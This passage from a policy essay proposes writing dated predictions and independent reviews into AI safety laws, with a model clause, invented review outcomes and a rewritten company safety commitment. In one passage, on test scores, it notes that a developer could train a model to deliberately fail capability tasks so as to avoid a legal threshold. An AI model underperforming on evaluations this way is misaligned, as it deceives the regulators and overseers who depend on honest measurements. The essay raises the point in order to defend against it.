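Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying explains the overruns better than honest error does, though they didn't claim final proof. They argued that honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters would have learned from decades of overruns. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors, and cites two studies in which forecasters and managers talked about deliberate misrepresentation. But some of the bias may come from the winner's curse, as Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge, since governments tend to approve the projects that look best on paper.

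*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) predicts that deliberate distortion will be strongest in big projects under heavy political pressure, and a contested AI law would face similar pressure. However, US agencies have tended to overestimate the benefits of their rules but, unlike railway promoters, haven't consistently underestimated the costs. One possible reason is that companies know their own costs and object when an agency's estimate is too low. Few people have both the data and the motive to challenge an estimate of benefits.

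A compulsory review would also give officials a reason to promise too little. If an agency could lose its rule by missing a target, an official who expected developers to report 80 percent of incidents on time might predict only 50 percent. Canada may have done something similar with its budget. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) cites research showing that Canada predicted larger deficits than it ran between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

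Governments in the euro area biased their forecasts the other way, making them too optimistic, because they would get into trouble for forecasting a deficit above 3 percent of GDP, the limit they had agreed to. Before the 2008 financial crisis, there was only one case of a euro country forecasting that it would be over the limit two years later. Yet euro countries broke the limit more often than countries outside the euro did. Governments that were already over it were especially optimistic. They underestimated the next year's deficit by about 1.7 percent of GDP more than non-euro countries with similarly large deficits did. Frankel and Schreger could not fully separate the effect of being over the limit from the effect of having a large deficit. Still, a developer that had to forecast its own compliance with an AI rule would have much the same incentive.

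Legislators who need votes also have a reason to promise too much, and they may have left office by the time of the review. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average cost overruns of 20 percent for roads, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 45 percent for rail. They speculate that roads had smaller overruns because their money more often comes from a fixed formula, while the other projects more often have to win a public vote. Frazier warns that legislators may also win over a bill's opponents by promising a faithful review, and that the review may then leave out critical information.

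### Companies and opponents

A regulated company can distort the result as well as the forecast. Suppose one developer has a quarter of the critical incidents covered by the invented reporting rule and reports each one a day late. At most 75 percent of incidents can then be reported on time, which is below the 80 percent target, so the legislature has to vote on whether to keep the rule. If the fine for late reports is small, the company may be willing to pay it for a chance of repeal.

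Companies sometimes mislead people who rely on their forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester mention executives who pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments suggests that milder distortion can happen without fraud.

Opponents may be able to attack a rule without distorting anything, because at least one of its predictions will probably fail. Suppose a rule contains five independent predictions, each a range with an 80 percent chance of including the result. The chance that at least one misses is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten predictions, it is 89 percent. Opponents can quote the miss and ignore the rest. A new government can also use the review to do what it already wanted, as with the American vehicle limits.

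AI safety rules already have organised opponents who could use written predictions against them. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes the campaign against SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed that year. The bill's critics largely kept opposing it even after substantial concessions. Leicht expects them to be more effective against the next bill, because they now know each other and which arguments to use.

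### Warnings that did not come true

AI safety campaigners gain attention from alarming forecasts, but may lose credibility if those forecasts later seem wrong. Leicht, who works on AI policy at a think tank, argues that this happened with warnings that AI could help people create dangerous pathogens. The warnings made an abstract risk easy to grasp, but led some decision-makers to think it was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had stressed that risk lost credibility.

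This account comes from one observer who did not survey the decision-makers, but the mechanism is plausible. It could also hurt campaigners whose forecasts were accurate. Suppose a group warns of ten independent dangers and correctly gives each a 10 percent chance of occurring by a certain date. There is a 35 percent chance that none will occur, and the group will then seem to have been wrong ten times. A predicted harm can also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. People still argue about whether the year 2000 computer bug was a false alarm or a disaster that programmers prevented.

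The biological warnings may have been early rather than wrong. Leicht was writing in December 2024, shortly before AI crossed the threshold that most biosecurity experts had not expected it to reach before 2030, but Anthropic's later trial left the size of the risk unclear. If the warnings had specified which ability would arrive, by what date, and how much harm would follow, people could have seen which part was mistaken.

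The public still seems to be listening, despite any loss of credibility. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention, Fortune (2026) argued that warnings of human extinction had become acceptable in political debate. It pointed to Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, senators from opposite ends of American politics, and to more than 100 million accounts on X. But this attention could lead to greater disappointment if campaigners attach dates to their warnings and the predicted harm doesn't happen by then.

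### Should drafters leave the predictions out?

These incentives are a serious argument against the whole proposal. If a danger has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a precaution against it may well be justified. But the danger will probably not have arrived by then, and a prediction in the law could make the precaution look foolish. Leicht points out that rules about future technology impose their costs at once and bring their benefits later. By the first review, companies might have been complaining about the paperwork for years, while supporters might have few benefits to point to.

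Drafters who foresee this will prefer predictions that can't fail, such as predictions about something nobody can measure. Euro countries later agreed on a budget rule that allows for booms and recessions. Frankel and Schreger think this makes economic sense, but it also gives a government that misses its forecast an excuse. The government can blame a recession, and even years later economists find it hard to say how much of a deficit a recession caused. Drafters of an AI law would have the same excuse if they predicted fewer incidents "relative to the underlying risk."

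Reviews would also take up the time of staff who are already scarce. Frazier notes that California's privacy agency fell behind its legal deadlines for writing rules, and a court then delayed their enforcement. A new AI regulator that fell behind in the same way would have to take staff away from writing rules or testing models to check its earlier predictions.

The best reply is that people judge rules against predictions even when nobody has written any down. Leicht says that policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but the hedges were lost in hurried meetings and press coverage, leaving the dire scenarios. Advocates were then blamed for a forecast that many of them had not made. Without a written forecast, people also judge with hindsight. After a few quiet years they think the danger was always exaggerated, and after a disaster they think it was obvious. The two sides also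 don't have to agree on what counts as success, which is partly why both could claim support from the studies of the assault weapons ban.

This reply is convincing about hindsight, but less so about political attacks. Opponents can quote an official figure more effectively than a half-remembered speech, and they can leave out the words "20 percent chance" as easily when quoting a statute as when quoting a briefing. A written forecast mainly helps with people who are willing to look it up, such as judges, auditors and undecided legislators. The reply also doesn't address the shortage of staff, which is a good reason to reserve full reviews for the few rules that matter most. The obvious remedy for vague or slanted predictions is to have someone other than the drafter write them.

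### Independent and rival forecasts

The budget research gives some support for independent forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that, among euro countries over the deficit limit, the excess optimism was about 2.7 percent of GDP smaller where an independent public body published its own budget forecasts. No EU government was legally bound to use those forecasts, so publishing a rival forecast may be enough to make a government more careful. But governments that care about honest forecasts may also be more likely to set up such bodies, so the bodies may not account for all of the difference.

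Chile's government has to use the forecasts of a panel of independent experts. Austria's government can use its own forecasts, but must publicly justify any departure from those of an economic research institute. The Austrian arrangement would suit an AI law better, because legislators are unlikely to let outsiders dictate the text of a statute. They could still put the probability of an outcome at 80 percent when the independent body put it at 55, but they would have to explain why.

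Independent forecasters can still be too optimistic, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend correcting for this with reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate by the average error in similar past cases. If past railways cost 40 percent more than predicted, a forecaster would raise the estimate for a new one by 40 percent. Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for some public investments. Flyvbjerg helped develop it, but he and Bester also cite favourable evaluations by other researchers. AI rules are too new to have a good reference class, so forecasters would have to borrow one from other kinds of regulation and give a wide range.

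Flyvbjerg and Bester also want to reward forecasters who are right and punish those who are wrong. For a safety rule, rewards and penalties should depend on the forecast's accuracy, not on whether the rule met its target, because officials who are punished when a rule falls short will predict smaller effects.

A large forecasting panel would be harder to pressure than a single office, and its members' disagreements would show legislators how uncertain the forecast was. It would probably be more useful for predicting AI abilities than for predicting a law's effects.

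Legislators could also have supporters and opponents each register a forecast. Suppose the sponsors of the reporting rule predict that developers will report 80 percent of incidents on time at a cost of $1 million per company, and the opponents predict 45 percent at $20 million. If the results turn out to be 60 percent and $3 million, the opponents will have been slightly closer on reporting and the sponsors much closer on cost. The opponents could not then present the missed reporting target as proof that they had been right about the rule.

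Less evidence supports using rival forecasts than using independent ones. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on a measure and a data source to avoid the stalemate of the minimum wage studies. Some opponents would refuse to take part, because attacking someone else's forecast is safer than offering one. The legislature could publish their refusal, but it could hardly make them submit a forecast.

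### Betting on the effects of a rule

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a specified event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 70 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at roughly 70 percent. People who exaggerate lose money, so some scholars want to use these markets to discipline regulators.

Abramowicz (2004), in *Information Markets, Administrative Decisionmaking, and Predictive Cost-Benefit Analysis*, proposes a market in the result of a future review. When an agency considered a rule, traders would bet on what a cost-benefit analysis would find some years later. Because nobody would know who would do that analysis, the price would reflect an average reviewer's likely conclusion. The officials proposing the rule couldn't skew this prediction to suit themselves. The proposal depends on solving several technical problems, including manipulation.

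The economist Robin Hanson would go further, making a policy law when an approved market clearly estimated that it would increase a measure of national welfare (as described in Hahn and Tetlock, 2006). In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock suggest more modestly that markets could help measure the effects of regulation. They found that governments' own analyses often fell short of accepted guidelines and were only weakly connected to the final decisions.

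Traders can bet on a proposed rule's effects, but if the rule is rejected, there are no effects to settle the bets. *Information Markets*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, suggests paying traders the market price from before the rejection. Alternatively, each bet could count only if the government adopts a particular policy, as Lucas and Mormann propose for climate change. But the prices of such bets can mislead. Suppose traders expect 50 break-ins at AI companies if a security law passes and 30 if it doesn't. They may think the law would do harm, or that Congress will pass it only if break-ins are already rising.

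Prediction markets can also be manipulated. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in several hundred of 817 markets on the site Manifold. Each bet was large enough to move the price by five percentage points. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but an effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. A market on one clause of an AI law might attract few traders, and an AI company could easily afford to move its price.

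This is a particular worry if anything important depends on the price. *Information Markets, Elections and Contracts*, a theoretical paper, proposes letting politicians promise not to seek re-election unless a market on their policy's long-term performance reaches a certain price. That would discourage empty promises but also give the politicians' rivals a reason to push the price down.

Some traders would also have inside information. *Democrats press White House on prediction market betting by staff* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that two senators asked the White House how it stops employees from betting on confidential information. President Trump's teleprompter operator had allegedly made $100,000 by betting on the president's speeches. Insiders can make a price more accurate, but an employee of an AI company who bets on its incident count may also be able to change the count.

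Political opposition may end even a well-designed market. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped plans for a market on political events after critics accused it of proposing "terrorism futures" (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*). Bets on AI disasters would probably provoke a similar reaction. A market on a less controversial question, such as next year's rate of late incident reports, could supplement a panel's forecast, but its price shouldn't decide what happens to a rule.

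### Who should carry out the review?

The agency that enforces the rule shouldn't review it, for the reasons seen in the British and American record. The body that made the forecast shouldn't review it either, even if it is independent, because it would be judging its own work.

For a US federal law, the Government Accountability Office is probably the best choice of auditor. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. The office would need help with the technical work. Leicht praises several governments' AI safety institutes for gaining expertise and broad respect while mostly avoiding partisan fights. They were most likely to lose that advantage when governments gave them controversial rules to enforce. An institute could therefore test the models and collect the data, leaving enforcement to the regulator and the verdict to the auditor.

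Frazier suggests that the AI centres at several American law schools could evaluate laws. The centres could do useful second reviews, and a state without a strong auditor might need them to do the first review too. But they would have to disclose any money from AI companies or campaign groups, and without legal powers they would depend on companies to share data voluntarily.

Flyvbjerg and Bester want forecast audits to be independent of politics and open to scrutiny by outside experts, the public and the press. An AI law would therefore need to give the reviewer a right to see company records, a budget for the whole review period and the power to publish without a minister's approval. Outsiders should be able to see the data and calculations, except for genuine security secrets.

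None of this would stop a determined legislature from cutting the reviewer's budget or abolishing the office. But it would have to do so openly, either before it knew what the review would find or after a damaging draft, when everyone could guess the reason.

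## How could such a clause be drafted for AI?

A legislature that wanted to combine written predictions with an independent review would find few working examples to copy. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US federal programmes, mostly on health, safety and the environment, that practised "planned adaptation", meaning that the government had committed to re-examining a policy and was gathering new evidence to do so. Five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified.

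Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies had changed rules without collecting evidence. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, evaluated its old rules well, including the one requiring a third brake light, but its staff didn't know of any case where it had used the results to adjust a rule.

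The most complete example was the EPA's limit on airborne particles. Congress told the EPA to review its air standards every five years, and later paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the EPA replaced its limit on all airborne particles with one on particles under 10 micrometres, and later added one for those under 2.5. The reviews ran late, and several began only after lawsuits. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked apart from those who decided whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also noticed that outsiders, often Congress, had imposed these arrangements on the agencies.

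Laws that merely require repeated reviews are more common. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University report at least 20 US statutes that set a fixed review interval, and at least 20 more with vaguer wording such as "periodically". Agencies carried out these reviews inconsistently, but interviews with officials suggested that a fixed interval made a review more likely. The agencies that reviewed best collected data continuously instead of rushing to finish a report by the due date.

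### A model clause

The clause below is for an imagined US federal law. Every number and date in it is illustrative.

> (1) Duties. From 1 January 2028, a frontier AI developer must report each serious incident to the regulator within fifteen days of discovering it. The developer must also let the government's testing institute examine each new frontier model at least thirty days before release.
>
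> (2) Predictions. Congress adopts the predictions in the schedule for 2029. They assume that at least 80 percent of known serious incidents will involve models running on the developers' own systems.
>
> (3) Data. From 1 July 2027, developers must log every suspected incident and every flaw that outside testers report to them. The institute must also test models released before the duties begin. For the review, it must keep using the definitions of 1 January 2028, even if the legal definitions change.
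>
> (4) Review. By 1 July 2030, the Government Accountability Office must publish the results beside the predictions. For any result below its minimum, it must name the main cause: developers broke the rule, they obeyed it but it had no effect, the assumption in (2) failed, or something else. The Office may see all company records. It may withhold genuine security secrets, but must say which findings depend on them.
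>
> (5) Early review. If the institute finds the assumption in (2) false for two quarters in a row, the Office must publish a short review within ninety days.
>
> (6) Consequences. If every result reaches its minimum and the assumption holds, the duties continue and the Office sets the next review date, no more than three years away. If developers broke the rule, then from the following month inspectors may examine their logs without notice. In any other case, the regulator must publish a proposed remedy within ninety days, and Congress must vote within six months on whether to keep, amend or repeal the duty concerned.
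>
> (7) Default. If a review is late or inconclusive, or if Congress does not vote, the duties continue. A late or inconclusive review passes to an outside reviewer, whose budget this Act sets aside. If a developer caused the delay by withholding data, the inspections in (6) begin for that developer.

The schedule gives the predictions:

| Measure for 2029 | Expected without the Act | Predicted with the Act | Chance of reaching the prediction | Minimum |
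|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents known by any route that developers reported on time | 30% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Serious flaws found by outside testers that developers fixed within 30 days | 40% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Median time a skilled team needs to get past a new model's safeguards | 10 hours | 40 hours | 55% | 20 hours |

An independent panel would write the figures, and Congress could change them if it explained why. The minimum would be the smallest result that Congress thinks justifies the cost of the duty.

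The consequences depend on the minimum because at least one of the three predictions will probably fail. If they are independent, the chance that all of them come true is about 25 percent (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.55). If the clause punished every miss, Congress would probably have to defend even a useful law.

### Three imagined results

Suppose the review is finished in 2030. These are three sets of results it might contain, all invented:

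| Measure | Predictions met | The rule failed | AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported on time | 83% | 38% | 40% |
| Flaws fixed within 30 days | 78% | 42% | 76% |
| Time to get past safeguards | 44 hours | 11 hours | 42 hours |

**If the predictions are met**, the duties continue without a vote, and the auditor chooses the next review date. The auditor should still check the estimates of what would have happened without the Act. If a skilled team already needed 35 hours to get past the safeguards on models released in 2027, the law may have caused little of the rise to 44 hours. The early tests in paragraph 3 would reveal this.

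**The rule failed.** The auditor finds that each duty failed for a different reason. According to the logs, developers labelled many incidents "under investigation" for months and claimed they hadn't yet discovered them, so the fifteen-day reporting period never began. The auditor concludes that the developers broke the reporting rule, and surprise inspections begin the next month.

The developers obeyed the testing rule and let testers examine every model, but they fixed 42 percent of the flaws, about as many as the panel had expected without the Act. The Act hadn't required them to fix any. The regulator might propose that developers fix serious flaws before release, and Congress would have to vote on whether to add this requirement, keep the testing rule as it was or drop it. If Congress didn't vote, the testing would continue even though the auditor had found it useless, which is the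 main drawback of letting a rule continue by default.

**AI changed.** By 2029, anyone can download capable models. Of 100 known incidents, 60 involve copies that outsiders run on their own computers, where the developers can rarely see what happens. Developers report six of those 60 on time, and 34 of the 40 on their own systems. That is 40 percent overall, half the predicted rate, but 85 percent of the incidents they were well placed to notice.

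The assumption in paragraph 2 has failed, because only 40 percent of incidents involved the developers' own systems. If the share had fallen below 80 percent in the last two quarters of 2028, the auditor would have published an early review by spring 2029, more than a year before the main one. The regulator might then propose a reporting duty for companies that rent out computers to run downloaded models. The developers' duty would continue in the meantime.

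The reporting results in the last two cases are almost the same, 38 and 40 percent, but the remedies are very different. If Congress hadn't written down its assumption, developers who broke the rule could more easily blame a change in technology, and opponents could more easily call a useful rule a failure. The list of causes includes "something else" because Congress won't foresee every change that matters.

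### What the reviewer can see and publish

Under the clause, the institute collects the evidence, the auditor judges it and Congress decides. This division of roles follows the one that McCray and colleagues found in all five programmes. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* distinguishes three goals of review: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning how to regulate better in general. An auditor who reviews many rules can help with the last goal by learning which kinds of predictions tend to be wrong.

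Paragraph 4 lets the auditor decide what to withhold because companies can withhold too much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that its evaluators had extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, but METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An auditor needs the same right. ACUS also recommends publishing data, where appropriate, in a form that lets outsiders repeat the analysis.

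### Should a date or an event start the review?

According to Bennear and Wiener, statutes with fixed review intervals seldom include an explanation of how legislators chose the intervals. Like ACUS, Bennear and Wiener would choose an interval by weighing the pace of change against the cost of each review.

For AI, these considerations conflict. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of task that AI can complete. At that pace, the length would grow about threefold in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2) and about a hundredfold in two years (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102). Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 85 hours after six months, or roughly two working weeks, and about 2,700 hours after two years, or more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but even half as many doublings would mean a tenfold increase between reviews held two years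 apart.

A full review every six months would keep up better, but there would usually be too few incidents by then to show whether the rule had worked. The model clause therefore sets a date for reviewing whether the rule works, and uses an event to trigger a check of whether its assumptions still hold. The institute can check an assumption every quarter with little effort. ACUS also suggests staying flexible by setting only the first review date and choosing the next during that review, as paragraph 6 does.

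The five programmes include both scheduled and event-triggered reviews. EPA reviews its air standards on a schedule. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) identifies a gap in this approach because the schedule doesn't depend on conditions. In aviation, an accident triggers an investigation, which works because the NTSB keeps trained teams on standby. An AI law with an event trigger would likewise have to fund staff who might have no early reviews to do in some quarters.

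A trigger based on an AI test score would be less reliable than one based on where incidents happen. In January, METR (2026) reported that the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. If a law set a threshold of 100 hours and a model's best estimate was 60, a range that wide would extend to 138, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

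A developer could also influence the score. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's result significantly. The post is about developers who want a high score, but one that wanted to avoid a legal duty might train its model to fail a few tasks. If a law must use a test score, an outside body should run the test on secret tasks, and the law should state what happens when the score's uncertainty range includes the threshold.

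### Expire, continue or tighten?

When a review is late, whether the rule should stay in force by default depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. Suppose a reporting duty costs companies $40 million a year and, if it works, lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $500 million a year on average. Keeping it for another year is then worth the cost if there is more than an 8 percent chance that it works (40 ÷ 500). These figures are invented, and a critic could assume a much smaller reduction in risk. But Congress can stop most of the paperwork costs later, while deaths and lost incident records are permanent.

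**Continuing** therefore suits reporting and testing duties, but it gives the rule's supporters little reason to hurry a review, as the British departments showed. The reserved budget and outside reviewer in paragraph 7 are meant to make delay less useful to them.

**Expiry** suits powers and exemptions that would be dangerous to leave in place without review. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to use more waivers, pilot programmes and other temporary permissions, so that companies can deploy AI lawfully while officials gather evidence about its risks and benefits. When a waiver expires, the original protection returns. Expiry may also suit a restriction that could do harm that is hard to reverse, such as a ban that could end a promising line of medical research.

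**Tightening** the rule when a review is late suits cases where the regulated company controls the evidence. A developer that expects a bad review gains from withholding data if the rule continues unchanged, and gains even more if the rule expires. If inspections become stricter instead, the developer has a reason to cooperate. But officials who want a stricter rule could then stall the review themselves, so paragraph 7 tightens the rule only for a developer that caused the delay.

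### How strong should the consequence be?

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that many changes to the law happen automatically. Legislators would pass some rules now, such as extra unemployment benefits if job losses mount, that would take effect only if AI had certain effects or reached certain levels of ability. Other rules would adjust gradually, with safety duties growing stricter as models became more powerful. Companies would know in advance what to expect, and legislators wouldn't have to guess what will happen.

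An automatic change works only as well as the measure that triggers it, though, and a measure can become badly outdated, as the one in the old limits on supercomputer exports did. The GW Regulatory Studies Center proposes a much weaker approach, in which each new rule would include a plan for what the agency will learn and a schedule of nonbinding reviews.

The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but McCray and colleagues cite a congressional report that it had made well over 10,000 and that the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 percent. A report on late AI paperwork would attract much less attention, because the NTSB has a strong reputation and usually speaks after a crash that the public remembers. Even with the NTSB's advantages, the FAA didn't act in time on the close encounters near Washington.

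The model clause matches the strength of each consequence to how easily Congress could reverse it. Surprise inspections are cheap and easy to stop, so they start automatically. A new duty to repair flaws needs more judgement, so the regulator has to propose it in public. Only Congress can repeal the law. Each house of Congress controls its own procedures, so it could set aside the requirement to vote, but it would have to do so openly.

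### Rewriting a company's promise

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment quotes a rule from the safety framework that OpenAI had at the time. Under this rule, the company would not release a model if it still rated the model's risk above "medium" after adding its safeguards. OpenAI has since changed the framework. Like Karnofsky's own example, the rule contained no date or effect prediction. For biological weapons, a fuller version might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

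> We commit not to release a model that reaches the threshold until the safeguards below are in place. A model reaches the threshold if, without safeguards, it enables at least 10 percent of novices to complete a laboratory exercise that uses harmless materials to imitate the hardest steps of making a weapon. Our capability forecast, made on 1 March 2027, is that the chance of one of our models reaching the threshold is 25 percent by the end of 2027, 60 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2029. Our delivery target is to have, by 31 December 2027, safeguards that a skilled outside team cannot get past in 200 hours, and security that an outside auditor considers highly likely to stop terrorist groups from stealing the model. We predict that, with these safeguards, no more than 2 percent of novices will complete the exercise. With the safeguards we would have built without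 this commitment, we would expect 6 percent. We put the chance that this prediction is right at 70 percent.

The company aims to deliver the safeguards by the date when the chance of needing them reaches 25 percent. For a worse danger, it might choose 5 percent, which would mean starting much sooner.

**If the capability arrives early**, say in September 2027, the safeguards aren't ready and the company must hold the model back. It should also tell the government within four business days, the limit ARI proposes for reporting a major change in how far AI has automated a company's research. The company should then publish a new forecast for the next threshold and bring forward any work that depended on the old forecast. An early arrival wouldn't prove that the old forecast was bad, since the company had given it a 25 percent chance.

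**If no model has reached the threshold by the end of 2029**, the company will have paid for safeguards it hasn't yet needed. It had put the chance of this at 20 percent. An outside reviewer could let it suspend the most expensive measures, provided it could restore them before releasing a more capable model. The commitment would stay in force, because the danger might only be delayed.

**If the result is ambiguous**, the company needs to follow a rule it wrote beforehand. Suppose 7 percent of novices complete the exercise, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 percent. As a safety buffer, the company could promise to apply the safeguards whenever the top of the range is above 10 percent, and give outside testers 90 days to run a larger trial. It could keep developing the model in the meantime. Admitting doubt would then burden the company much less than a pause would, which should reduce the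 pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If the larger trial was also unclear, as Anthropic's own trial was, the safeguards would stay.

Skladany's objections to if-then commitments would also apply to this one. Such commitments "carry no penalties", they don't cover every developer, and each company decides for itself what is safe enough. A legislature could fix the first two problems by putting the same text into a law, and the third by having an outside body run the tests.

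### Which kinds of AI rule suit the clause?

| Kind of rule | Fit | What to predict | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Very good | Share of known incidents that companies report | Continue |
| Testing duties | Good | Flaws fixed, time needed to get past safeguards | Continue |
| Thresholds | Good, with frequent checks | Number of developers covered, dangerous models missed | Continue |
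| Bans | Poor | Evasion and side effects | Depends on which harm is harder to reverse |
| Emergency powers | Very poor | How often officials use them | Expire quickly |

Reporting duties suit such a clause best because they produce much of the evidence needed to review them and other rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to generate evidence. Demanding strong proof before acting can leave some risks neglected, and the paper cites tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where calls for more evidence helped delay regulation. Companies will report more honestly if honest reporting doesn't hurt them. Under ARI's plan, developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

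Testing duties are nearly as suitable, since testers can produce a lot of data in a few weeks. But giving testers access is easy to count and may achieve nothing, as in the imagined failure above, so a good prediction would be about what developers do with the findings.

A threshold affects safety indirectly, by deciding whom a rule covers, but its drafters can still make useful predictions about coverage. ARI proposes regulating developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It also proposes that the regulator review the computing figure on a fixed cycle. If Congress also predicted that the threshold would cover four to eight companies in 2029, a count of 15 would start a review without anyone having to prove that the threshold had failed.

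Such a clause is harder to draft for a ban, partly because a ban removes the activity that a reviewer would need to observe. Bans also often rest on values. The GW Regulatory Studies Center distinguishes between what analysts can estimate beforehand, what they can learn only by watching, and value judgements that data can't settle. Even if an employer showed that software reads workers' emotions accurately, people could still reasonably want to ban it. A legislature can predict how many companies will evade a ban or what useful products it will block, but it should say which part of its case doesn't depend on evidence.

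Officials need emergency powers for dangers they failed to foresee, so attaching a dated prediction to those powers makes little sense. A short time limit and court review are better protection. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could immediately halt the development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered it, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Congress could still require a yearly report of how many orders officials issued and how many the courts rejected.
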